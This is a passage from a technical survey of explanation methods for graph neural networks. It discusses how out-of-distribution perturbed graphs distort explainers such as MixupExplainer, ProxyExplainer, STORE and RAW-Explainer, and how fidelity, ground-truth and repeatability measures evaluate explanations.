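The running times are more informative than the precision scores. Plain gradients reached a precision of 0.94 on the same task with an untrained network with random weights, so high precision here doesn't show that an explainer has found what the model uses. SubgraphX took over 80 minutes per node, which is a practical obstacle however accurate it is, and Funke and colleagues left it out of their tests on real datasets for that reason.

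## When the perturbed graphs look unlike the training data

A nitro group on its own is a graph with three atoms and two bonds. Molecules in the larger version of MUTAG average about 30 of each, and the nitrogen atom in their nitro groups always has a third neighbour, which the bare group lacks. If a model gives this fragment a low probability of being mutagenic, either the fragment lacks evidence that the model relies on, or the model is responding erratically because its training data contained nothing similar. An explainer that uses only the model's output can't distinguish these cases.

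Graphs unlike those a model learned from are called out-of-distribution. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explains that such inputs arise because real data obey constraints, and combining parts of different inputs usually breaks them. Molecules, for example, obey valency rules, which limit how many bonds each atom can form. Removing bonds or atoms can therefore create molecules that could never appear in the training data, as Wu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022).

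### Evidence of a shift

Wu and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly recognised a house-shaped motif in a synthetic graph. When the model received only the house, it gave the class "house" a probability of 0.21. It gave the same class a probability of 0.70 when it received a different subgraph that contained less information about the class. An explainer that looks for sufficient subgraphs would have ranked the less informative subgraph higher.

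*MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) compared the model's embeddings of whole graphs with those of their true explanations. The average cosine similarity was 0.58 on BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains a house or a five-node cycle, and 0.78 on MUTAG. This is weak evidence by itself that the explanations look unlike the training data, because a graph that has lost most of its content should have a different embedding.

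Knowledge graphs provide a better test. Their nodes are entities, such as people and places, and their edges are facts that relate them. In *RAW-Explainer*, Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) compared a model that predicts missing facts with a second model of the same architecture, which they trained with edges randomly dropped. They then removed edges at random and measured how highly each model ranked the correct answers. The score, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

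| Edges removed | None | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL-995, original model | 0.462 | 0.130 | 0.057 |
| NELL-995, trained with dropped edges | 0.472 | 0.455 | 0.364 |
| WN18RR, original model | 0.551 | 0.437 | 0.196 |
| WN18RR, trained with dropped edges | 0.553 | 0.496 | 0.289 |
| FB15k-237, original model | 0.422 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| FB15k-237, trained with dropped edges | 0.427 | 0.412 | 0.342 |

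Removing a tenth of the edges from NELL-995 left enough information for the second model to do almost as well as before, but the original model's score fell by more than two thirds. Missing facts alone can't account for most of that drop. On FB15k-237, the two models' scores stayed close, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the dataset.

Fractional edge weights can cause similar errors. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* gives an example in which a GCN classifies a BA-2Motifs graph correctly but misclassifies it when the weights of the motif's edges are reduced to 0.9 and those of all other edges to 0.3, although the motif is almost intact. Part of the cause may be that messages shrink, which Luo and colleagues call Scale Drift.

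### Joining the explanation to another graph

MixupExplainer puts the candidate explanation into new surroundings before running the model. It changes the loss of an existing mask-learning explainer, either GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. MixupExplainer takes a second graph b at random from the dataset, removes b's own explanation, and attaches the rest of b to the explanation of graph a. With A for an adjacency matrix and M for a mask, the edge weights of the combined graph are

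$$M_{\text{mix}} = \lambda M_a + (A_b - \lambda M_b)$$

With λ = 1, the combined graph has a's explanation and everything in b except b's explanation. A few random edges join the two parts. The model predicts a label for the combined graph, and the loss compares this prediction with the label of a.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the combined graphs are at least as close to the original distribution as bare explanations are. The proof assumes that explanations and their surroundings occur independently, in which case swapping the surroundings leaves the distribution unchanged. This assumption would fail if, for example, half the molecules in a dataset had a nitro group attached to a ring and the other half had a different group attached to a chain. Half of the random combinations would then be of a kind that never occurs in the data.

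The implementation adds other differences. It keeps the nodes of both graphs, so combining two 30-atom molecules gives a 60-atom graph in which many of a's atoms have almost no connections left. The random edges joining the two graphs also ignore valency. The combined graphs still had embeddings closer to the originals on five of the six datasets tested. Similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.90 on BA-2Motifs, but only from 0.78 to 0.85 on MUTAG.

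Mixing raised PGExplainer's AUC for finding annotated edges from 0.679 to 0.920 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.829 to 0.955 on BA-Community. On MUTAG, the AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.871, a small gain compared with the standard deviation of about 0.08 across ten runs. GNNExplainer's AUC rose on all six datasets, by 0.006 to 0.209. Zhang and colleagues also found that AUC improved most on the datasets where mixing brought the embeddings closest to the originals, as expected if the shift caused the errors.

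The best value of λ on BA-2Motifs, 0.1, is hard to reconcile with this account. At that value, edges in a's explanation have a weight of at most 0.1, while edges in b's explanation have a weight of at least 0.9, so the model has to predict a's label from a graph in which b's motif is much stronger. MixupExplainer beat the baselines for all values of λ from 0.05 to 1, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing 0.1, but its best performance may have a different cause from the one the theory gives.

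### Generating a stand-in

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object to MixupExplainer's independence assumption and train a generator to produce suitable surroundings. Their explainer, ProxyExplainer, estimates how well an explanation G′ supports the label Y by averaging the model's predictions over generated graphs that stand in for it:

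$$P(Y\mid G') \approx \mathbb{E}_{\tilde G\sim Q(\tilde G\mid G')}\big[P_\Phi(Y\mid \tilde G)\big]$$

Here Q is the generator and G̃ is a stand-in, or proxy graph. Wu and colleagues had used a similar average to score finished explanations. ProxyExplainer uses it to find them, in four steps:

1. An edge-scoring network like PGExplainer's splits the graph into an explanation and a remainder.
2. One autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, reconstructs the explanation.
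3. A second autoencoder adds random variation while it rebuilds the remainder.
4. The two results together form the proxy graph, which goes into the original model.

Training alternates between the generator and the explainer, and the generator's loss is lower when a proxy matches the original graph edge by edge. Proxies were closer to the original MUTAG molecules than true explanations were, with distances of 0.32 and 1.03 on a measure based on structural statistics such as how many neighbours nodes have.

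However, the generator's aim conflicts with the explainer's. Suppose the explainer wrongly selects a ring and leaves the nitro group in the remainder. A perfect generator would rebuild the nitro group too, and the model would predict "mutagenic" whatever the explainer had selected. Only the random variation in the remainder prevents this. The generator must therefore be accurate enough to produce realistic graphs but not so accurate that it restores evidence missing from the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that results on MUTAG were much worse without the loss for matching the original graph, so some realism helps.

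ProxyExplainer had the highest AUC on all six datasets tested. It beat the next best method by an average of 10.6% on the four molecule datasets and 7.5% on the two synthetic ones. These experiments used ten random seeds for the explainer but only one trained GCN per dataset.

*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, which has the same first author, repeated the comparison with ten separately trained GCNs per dataset. The table gives the AUC from the ProxyExplainer paper first, then that from the repeat.

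| | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.73, 0.67 | 0.91, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.73 |
| MUTAG | 0.83, 0.53 | 0.86, 0.80 | 0.98, 0.61 |
| Benzene | 0.79, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.58 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.66, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.44 | 0.93, 0.68 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.66 | 0.76, 0.72 |

In the repeat, ProxyExplainer came first among the three only on Benzene, and plain PGExplainer beat both repairs on the two carbonyl datasets. The new GCNs were also less accurate. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, they classified 75% of test molecules correctly, compared with 95% for the earlier GCN. A less accurate model may rely less on the annotated groups, which would lower the score of any faithful explainer. Still, the large gains in the original papers seem to depend on which trained model the explainers were applied to.

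### Retraining the model to handle masks

STORE, the method from the same paper, replaces the model that the explainer works on. It trains an ordinary explainer on the original model and uses it to select the top 90% of edges in each training graph. It then makes weighted copies of those graphs, sampling higher weights for the selected edges than for the rest, and trains a new model, the robust surrogate, on both the original graphs and the copies. Finally, it retrains the explainer on this surrogate and repeats the process with the top 70% of edges and then the top 50%.

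Setting the means of the two weight distributions 0.5 apart worked best on two of three datasets. At that distance, the paper's formulas give selected edges an average weight of about 0.75 and the others about 0.25. Few weights in the surrogate's training data are therefore close to zero, although most weights in a sparse mask are. In the experiments, the surrogate still classified graphs more accurately than the original GCN when only the explanation's edges had high weights.

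With GCN models, STORE raised the AUC in 23 of 25 combinations of explainer and dataset, but 17 of those gains were below 0.05. The largest gain was for PGExplainer on MUTAG, where the AUC rose from 0.533 to 0.774. Standard deviations across the ten runs were often between 0.1 and 0.3, so many of the smaller gains could be noise.

Training on altered graphs can also make a model worse. *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding out-of-distribution graphs to the training data can increase the number of examples a model needs. This doesn't seem to have happened with STORE, whose surrogates' test accuracy was within about 1.5 percentage points of the original models' on the three datasets compared.

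### Training an evaluator on incomplete graphs

RAW-Explainer also learns its mask on a substitute, which Kubo and colleagues call an evaluator. They train it on knowledge graphs with missing edges and drop more edges far from the entity in the query than close to it:

$$p_{\text{drop}} = \min(p_e \cdot \text{distance},\ p_{\max})$$

Distance-based dropping removes a smaller share of the edges near the query entity, because the relevant facts are usually close to it. On WN18RR, it removes 4% of the edges that touch the query entity, 8% of those at distance two and 10% of those further away. An evaluator trained this way coped better with small neighbourhoods. When Kubo and colleagues kept only the graph within four hops of the query entity, it scored 0.479, compared with 0.369 for an evaluator trained with uniform dropping.

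The explainer uses the original model's embeddings to score each edge and runs the evaluator on the masked graph. Its loss rewards masks that preserve the correct answer, and a random walk from the query entity and the likely answers favours connected explanations. Kubo and colleagues run the original model on each explanation to get the final scores.

RAW-Explainer beat the other learned explainers at most explanation sizes on all four datasets. However, a breakdown of the results on WN18RR suggests that the evaluator had little to do with it. These are the scores for explanations of 100 edges:

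| | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| RAW-Explainer | 0.499 |
| With uniform dropping for the evaluator | 0.496 |
| With the original model as evaluator | 0.494 |
| Random walk with the same settings, no learned mask | 0.498 |
| Learned mask, no random walk | 0.446 |
| PG-Explainer, the best other learned method | 0.470 |

Replacing the original model with the evaluator added 0.005, while the random walk added 0.053. One possible reason the evaluator added so little is that its training graphs are still very different from the explanations. The training graphs keep at least 90% of their edges on average, whereas an explanation of 100 edges keeps about one edge in 870.

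### Which model the explanation describes

The four methods need different access, and two of them learn the mask on a model that nobody has deployed.

| | Access to the original model | Data needed | Model that guides the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixupExplainer | gradients; embeddings with PGExplainer | other graphs | original |
| ProxyExplainer | gradients and embeddings | a set of graphs | original, on generated graphs |
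| STORE | gradients in the first round; embeddings with PGExplainer | training graphs with labels | retrained surrogate |
| RAW-Explainer | embeddings | training graph | retrained evaluator |

Chen and colleagues say they treat the model as a black box, but someone who can only query the model cannot use ProxyExplainer or the published versions of the other three methods.

The main objection to retraining is that it changes which model is being explained. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that if an altered input had been in-distribution, "we would be talking about a different model". On the knowledge graph NELL-995, removing edges badly damaged the original model's predictions but had little effect on those of the model trained with dropped edges. An explainer that uses the retrained model could therefore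 rate an edge as unimportant even if deleting it would ruin the deployed model's answer. The retrained model is used because it responds differently to missing edges, but this also makes it a poor guide to the original.

STORE's surrogate is only loosely connected to the original model. DnX trains its surrogate to copy the original model's outputs, but STORE trains on the true labels, so its training doesn't encourage the surrogate to repeat the original's mistakes. The paper argues that the two models behave alike in practice. Their predictions agreed on 94% of test graphs in BA-2Motifs, 83% in Fluoride-Carbonyl and 80% in MUTAG. Two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree on 87%, 63% and 66%.

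For one MUTAG molecule in five, STORE therefore explains a surrogate that makes the opposite prediction from the original model. A user can find these cases by running both models on the unaltered graph, and can discard the explanation if they disagree. Even when the models agree on the label, they may have used different evidence. The top-ranked edges from the original and surrogate explainers overlapped by 77% on MUTAG, but if the comparison used the top half of the edges, as in STORE's last round, random rankings would already overlap by 50%.

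The paper also offers a proof that the original model and the surrogate share an explanation. It applies to tasks with two classes under three conditions:

- Each graph has only one valid explanation.
- The explanation stays the same in any other graph that contains it.
- Both models are close to the lowest possible error, and that error is itself close to zero.

A molecule with two nitro groups, either of which is enough to determine the label, violates the first condition. So does a dataset in which some other pattern predicts the label as well as the nitro group does, and this is when a user most needs to know which pattern the model relies on. The third condition doesn't hold on MUTAG, where the GCNs misclassified 23% of test molecules. When all three conditions hold, every accurate model has the same explanation, so the explanation depends on the task and not on the particular model.

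Kubo and colleagues address a narrower version of the objection by keeping the evaluator's parameters fixed while they train the mask. This prevents the evaluator from adapting to the mask, but doesn't make the evaluator resemble the original model. They also aim to find facts that support the correct answer, even if the original model got it wrong. Using a substitute model is less of a problem for that purpose, but the result may not explain the original model's prediction. Their final scores do come from the original model, but it has to process very small graphs, so the distribution shift returns.

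MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer use the original model's predictions, but these depend partly on surroundings taken from another graph or produced by a generator. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) raise this concern about images, where some explainers fill removed regions with generated content. They doubt that this shows the effect of removing the region, and note that a plausible image can still be out-of-distribution.

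Their alternative leaves the model unchanged and scores how familiar each perturbed image is. The score is 1 if the image is as familiar as the original, 0 if it is no more familiar than a fully grey one, and in between otherwise. They multiply the model's probability by this score, so a probability of 0.9 on an image with a score of 0.2 becomes 0.18, as if the model had found little evidence. For a surrogate like LIME's, it would make more sense to keep the 0.9 and give the sample less weight in the fit. Familiarity scoring could work for graphs with query-only access to the deployed model, but the user would need training data to build the score.

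### Reasons to test unusual graphs

Realistic perturbations can hide what a model does. Suppose half of the training molecules contain both a nitro group and a ring, and the other half contain neither. A model ignores rings and gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 if there is a nitro group and 0.1 otherwise. A generator that follows the training data would add a nitro group to every ring, so the model would return 0.9 and the ring would seem to be a sufficient explanation. A molecule with a ring but no nitro group is unlike any in the training data, but submitting one returns 0.1 and shows that the model ignores the ring. MixupExplainer might reveal this because its random combinations can include such a molecule.

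Explanations that use unrealistic inputs have the opposite weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) changed a model only where data were rare. The model's predictions on ordinary inputs stayed almost the same, but Shapley values that rely on unrealistic inputs changed drastically. A chemist who will only submit real molecules may see this as an error in the explanation, but someone auditing a fraud detector may not, because fraudsters can deliberately create unusual transaction patterns. Likewise, the NELL-995 model's collapse is a weakness for anyone who plans to use the model on a knowledge graph with missing facts.

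*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. A model that treats perturbed inputs differently from ordinary ones can also mislead explainers that rely only on unusual inputs.

Someone with query-only access and a collection of real graphs can test an explanation by submitting it alone, then attaching it to parts of several other graphs and averaging the predictions. If the model predicts the label only for the larger graphs, the bare explanation may have been too unfamiliar, or the surroundings may have supplied the missing evidence. Submitting the same surroundings without the explanation helps to separate these possibilities, because if they produce the label by themselves, getting the label for the larger graphs is not evidence for the explanation.

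## Testing whether an explanation is right and repeatable

Nobody can look up the correct explanation of a trained model's prediction. *Zorro* compares collecting one to asking the model what it was thinking about. Researchers instead test explanations indirectly, either by planting a motif in synthetic data and checking whether the explainer finds it, or by measuring fidelity, which involves perturbing the graph and recording the output. Either test can reject a correct explanation or accept a wrong one. Explanations must also be repeatable, because one that changes with every run is hard to act on, even if it scores well on average.

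### Recovering a planted motif

A model may predict a label correctly without using the whole planted motif that determines it. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found this on BA-Shapes, a synthetic dataset with 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. The model classifies each node as the top, a shoulder or the bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. The benchmark treats the whole house as the true explanation. For left shoulder nodes, the model nearly always predicted correctly from the house alone, the roof triangle alone or the square alone, with similar certainty. An explainer that returned only the triangle could therefore describe the model correctly and still miss three of the house's six edges.

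They also measured how uncertain the model was when given different parts of the graph. The figures are average entropies, so lower values mean more certainty.

| Input to the model | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole computation graph | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the model is almost as uncertain when given the house as when given the target node alone. If these entropies use natural logarithms, the maximum for four classes is 1.39, so the model is close to undecided in all three cases. There is therefore little reason to expect the house to be a faithful explanation of those predictions.

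Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made a broader case against such comparisons in *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (2021). *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes three of the pitfalls:

- The model may rely on evidence other than the motif.
- The model may be a weak predictor with an entirely different rationale.
- The motif may be so easy to find that a trivial baseline recovers it, as Pereira and colleagues' baseline did without using the model.

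A mismatch between model and motif lowers the score of a good explainer, while an easy motif raises the score of a bad one.

The usual score, AUC, can also overstate an explainer's accuracy when the motif is a small part of the graph. Suppose a computation graph has 600 edges, six of them in the motif, and an explainer ranks 12 irrelevant edges above all six. The AUC is 0.98 because each motif edge still outranks 582 of the 594 others, but none of the six top-ranked edges belongs to the motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's AUC on BA-Shapes was 0.98 for both top and shoulder nodes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the highly ranked edges are correct, was only 0.69 for top nodes and 0.51 for shoulder nodes.

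The results also depend heavily on the size of the explanation, which evaluators often set to match the motif. For top nodes, GNNExplainer recovered 65% of the motif with a size setting of 6 and 98% with a setting of 20. The smaller explanations changed the model's prediction in 66% of cases. Across BA-Shapes, the model gave the final explanation a different label from the original graph in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer, 18% for PGExplainer and 39% for CF-GNNExplainer. The last figure is less of a concern because CF-GNNExplainer looks for edges whose deletion flips the label, and those edges need not produce the original label on their own.

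Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest running the model on several candidate motifs and treating the best one as the true explanation. This would reduce the mismatch with the model, but the choice would depend on the model's responses to isolated fragments, which sufficiency fidelity also measures.

### Why fidelity is circular

Fidelity metrics perturb the input to test explanations that were often produced by perturbation. GNNExplainer searches for a mask that preserves the prediction, and sufficiency fidelity then checks whether the explanation preserves it. Kosan and colleagues cite this match as one reason GNNExplainer scores well on sufficiency. A bigger problem is that the same model errors affect both the explainer and the test. If a model fails to recognise a bare nitro group, an explainer that queries the model on that fragment will reject it, and the group will also have poor sufficiency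 fidelity.

*GInX-Eval* measures the fidelity of three edge rankings that involve no explainer, and the results show how misleading fidelity can be. One ranking puts the annotated edges first, one puts them last, and one is random. On graphs made from images of digits, the ranking with the annotated edges last had by far the best fidelity. On BA-2Motifs, the random ranking did best. The annotated edges scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset except Benzene.

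*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports more encouraging results. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a mutagenicity dataset, its combined score for necessity and sufficiency correlated strongly with agreement with the ground truth. It compared actual explainers, whereas *GInX-Eval* included rankings that were bad by design. Fidelity may therefore rank reasonable explainers correctly but still fail to reject a bad explanation.

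### Retraining after removal

*GInX-Eval* lets the model adapt to the perturbed graphs, so unfamiliar inputs are less likely to lower its accuracy. An explainer ranks the edges of every graph. The evaluator removes the top 10% from the training and test graphs, fine-tunes the trained model on the reduced training graphs, and measures its test accuracy. It repeats this with larger percentages, up to 90%. The GInX score is 1 minus the test accuracy, so a high score means the removed edges were informative.

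The method worked as intended on BA-HouseGrid, where a planted house or grid determines the label. Removing the annotated edges first reduced accuracy sharply after the 10% level, and random removal began to reduce it after 20%. Removing the annotated edges last did not reduce accuracy. Without fine-tuning, all three orders made the model worse, even removing the annotated edges last.

The study covered 12 explainers and six graph-classification datasets. Removing edges at random did more damage than removing them in the order ranked by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer or PGExplainer, although the paper later describes RCExplainer and PGExplainer as performing well on the same score. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer were among the best, but scored about the same as the random and annotated rankings.

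Doing no better than random is weaker evidence against an explainer than it seems, because on every dataset except Benzene, even removing the annotated edges reduced accuracy only about as much as random removal did. Redundancy could produce this result. In a molecule with 26 bonds and two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the prediction, an explainer might rank one group first and the other last. Removing the top half of its ranking would leave the second group intact, while removing half the bonds at random would damage both groups 57% of the time. The random ranking would then get the higher GInX score, even though the explainer had found a sufficient explanation.

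Kosan and colleagues found similar redundancy when they removed explanations and retrained the model. The new model could be nearly as accurate as the original, so the explanations had captured only some of the signals in the data.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. If nitro groups and rings always occur together, a model may use only the nitro group. After the evaluator removes the nitro group, fine-tuning can teach the model to use the ring. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct explanation gets a low score. The opposite error is also possible if an explainer selects different kinds of bonds for different classes, because the gaps it leaves could reveal the label and fine-tuning could teach the model to use them.

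*GInX-Eval* recommends the method for models available only through an API. However, query access alone is not enough, because the evaluator has to fine-tune the model on labelled training graphs.

### Removing only part of the explanation

Zheng and colleagues keep the model fixed and make the perturbations smaller. Their Robust Fidelity scores use a random function E<sub>α</sub>, which selects each edge with probability α:

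$$\text{robust deletion fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S_i))_{y_i}\right]$$

$$\text{robust sufficiency fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(S_i\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G_i\setminus S_i))_{y_i}\right]$$

The deletion score removes each edge of the explanation S with probability α<sub>1</sub>. The sufficiency score keeps all of S and keeps each other edge in the graph with probability α<sub>2</sub>. Setting α<sub>1</sub> to 1 and α<sub>2</sub> to 0 gives the ordinary scores. Zheng and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9, with 50 samples. With those values, for a molecule with 26 bonds and a four-bond explanation, the deletion score removes 0.4 of the four bonds on average, and the sufficiency score removes 2.2 of the other 22. Both scores need only the model's probabilities, so query-only access is enough.

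One test of the scores started from the planted or annotated motif and made it worse by known amounts, removing between 0 and 90% of its edges and adding between 0 and 90% of the graph's other edges. It then computed the rank correlation between each score and the edit distance from the true motif. This correlation should be −1 for a good deletion score and 1 for a good sufficiency score.

| Model and dataset | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, robust | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, robust |
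|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The robust scores were also almost perfect for GIN on the other three datasets. These are large improvements, but the test is narrow because each correlation holds the share of added edges fixed. It therefore mainly measures whether a score detects missing motif edges, not whether it penalises irrelevant ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, like the ordinary ones, favour large explanations.

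The test also assumes that the model relies on the motif. On Tree-Grid with GIN, both versions of both scores put the explanations in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN may generalise poorly on this task. Alternatively, this GIN may rely on something other than the grid, in which case the scores could be right and the supposed ground truth wrong.

Small perturbations rarely damage every copy of a repeated group at once, a problem that also affects explainers with a low perturbation rate. Suppose losing every nitro group lowers the probability of "mutagenic" by 0.8. For a molecule with one group, the two-bond explanation has a robust deletion fidelity of 0.15, because at least one of its bonds is missing in 19% of samples. For a molecule with two groups, the four-bond explanation has a robust deletion fidelity of only 0.03, because both groups are damaged in fewer than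 4% of samples. Ordinary deletion fidelity is 0.8 for both molecules.

*F-Fidelity* (2024), a method not specific to graphs, combines random removal with fine-tuning. The model is fine-tuned on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. No explanations are used in this step, so the model can't learn to infer the label from an explainer's choices. Scoring then limits how much is removed, to keep inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model can be used to score every explainer, whereas *GInX-Eval* needs nine rounds of fine-tuning for each. The method was validated on explainers degraded by known amounts, which gave a correct ranking to compare against. The scores can also indicate how many parts of the input matter, if the explainer is faithful. However, they still describe the fine-tuned model, which may respond differently from the original.

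### Scoring explanations by generalisation

A proposal from February 2026 tests whether an explanation helps a new model cope with unfamiliar data. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reason that the true causes of a label should predict it under changed conditions, while accidental correlations may not. They train a model with an extra penalty that discourages it from responding to nodes outside the explanation. They then compare its accuracy on shifted data with that of an ordinary model:

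$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance}-\text{accuracy without guidance}}{\text{accuracy without guidance}}\times 100\%$$

To create the shifts, the researchers divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, then trained models on one part and tested them on the others. The study covered two synthetic and two molecule datasets, four architectures and eight explainers, and required training 11,200 models.

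Ground-truth explanations gave gains of 0.01% to 10.58% in the main results, which used graph attention networks. With GIN, they reduced accuracy in two of the four splits on a dataset of fluoride and carbonyl groups. Most explainers produced smaller gains than the ground truth on MUTAG, and many scored exactly zero on a dataset with planted triangles. The zeros arose largely because the procedure reduces each explainer's output to one common subgraph. On the triangle data, this subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which matches almost anywhere, so every node counted as important and the guidance had no effect.

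The positive scores may also be too high, because Zhang, Betala and Agarwal report the best result among the other three for each split. If guidance had no effect and each result were independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the best of three would be positive seven times out of eight.

EGS is more useful for finding causes in the data than for explaining a particular model. If a model relies on an accidental correlation, a faithful explanation should reveal it, but training a new model on that explanation would probably lead to a low EGS. A chemist looking for the substructure that makes molecules toxic might want such explanations to score low, but an auditor checking a deployed model would not.

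### Why the measures disagree

Even measures that keep the original model fixed can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and both rankings can be correct. In the four-node graph, keeping only a–b lowers the probability by 0.30 and keeping only c–d lowers it by 0.60, so sufficiency fidelity ranks a–b higher. Deleting a–b raises the probability by 0.30 and deleting c–d lowers it by 0.15, so deletion fidelity ranks c–d higher.

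*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) found that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The 2025 paper also recommended choosing a measure's settings to suit the task, and questioned whether faithfulness is always a sensible design goal for graph networks. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues had already found limitations in faithfulness measures when they applied several of them to networks that produce their own explanations.

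Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common criteria can reverse each other's rankings. Two are equivalent to sufficiency and deletion fidelity. The third, infidelity, measures the squared difference between the change in output predicted from an explanation's scores and the actual change. The paper divides each criterion into three choices: which perturbed inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

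Changing only the set of perturbed inputs can reverse a ranking. The table compares the infidelity (lower is better) of the two sets of scores from the linear surrogates for the four-node graph.

| Scores for a–b, a–c, c–d | Infidelity over single deletions | Infidelity over all eight subgraphs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| 0.04, 0.49, 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.034 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" does not specify which of these comparisons to make, so evaluators must justify their choice by the setting. Their example is credit decisions in the United States, where lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. Their framework does not cover methods that retrain the model,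 and it offers no single measure to replace the existing ones. It is useful because it requires evaluators to state what they are testing before they compare explainers.

### Running the same explainer again

GNNX-BENCH (Kosan et al., 2023) was one of the first broad tests of repeatability. It compared seven factual explainers (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, TAGExplainer, GEM, CF² and RCExplainer) and four counterfactual explainers (CF-GNNExplainer, CLEAR, and the counterfactual versions of CF² and RCExplainer). RCExplainer learns regions in which the model makes the same decision, then searches for edges that matter throughout a region.

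They ran five of the factual explainers with three random seeds on the same trained model and compared the resulting ten-edge explanations. The measure was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in at least one. They then compared explanations for a GCN with explanations for three other architectures in the same way. The table gives averages for the explainers with the lowest and highest similarity between seeds, and the similarity expected between two random selections of ten edges from a graph of average size.

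| Dataset | Random selection | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| MUTAG | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| IMDB-B | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| AIDS | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
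| NCI1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

A similarity of 0.18 means two ten-edge explanations share only about three edges. The high values on AIDS are less impressive than they look because its graphs average only 16 edges, so even random selections overlap considerably.

GNNExplainer's explanations differ almost as much between seeds as between architectures, so its results are weak evidence of whether the architectures rely on different edges. RCExplainer provides better evidence, because the similarity between its explanations falls from 0.88 to 0.40 on Proteins when the architecture changes, much more than its random variation can account for. Different architectures may well use different evidence, so a stable explainer should sometimes give different explanations for them.

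Kosan and colleagues also added random edges to the graphs. The more edges they added, the more the explanations changed, especially on IMDB-B, whose graphs are dense. PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which train on many graphs, were more stable than GNNExplainer and CF², which optimise each explanation separately.

GNNExplainer chose different edges when the seed changed, but its sufficiency scores stayed stable. Kosan and colleagues conclude that many predictions have several explanations of similar quality, which fits *Zorro*'s finding of multiple non-overlapping explanations. An explanation that changes between seeds is therefore not necessarily wrong.

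The similarity scores for counterfactual explainers are harder to interpret because they compare the whole edited graphs. RCExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.98 between seeds on Mutagenicity, where it usually changed one edge. But if two runs each delete a different edge from a graph with 31 edges, the edited graphs still score 0.94. Many of the counterfactuals were also unrealistic. On the same dataset, Kosan and colleagues expected about 233 of RCExplainer's edited molecules to be connected, but only 70 were.

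### Small edits that preserve the prediction

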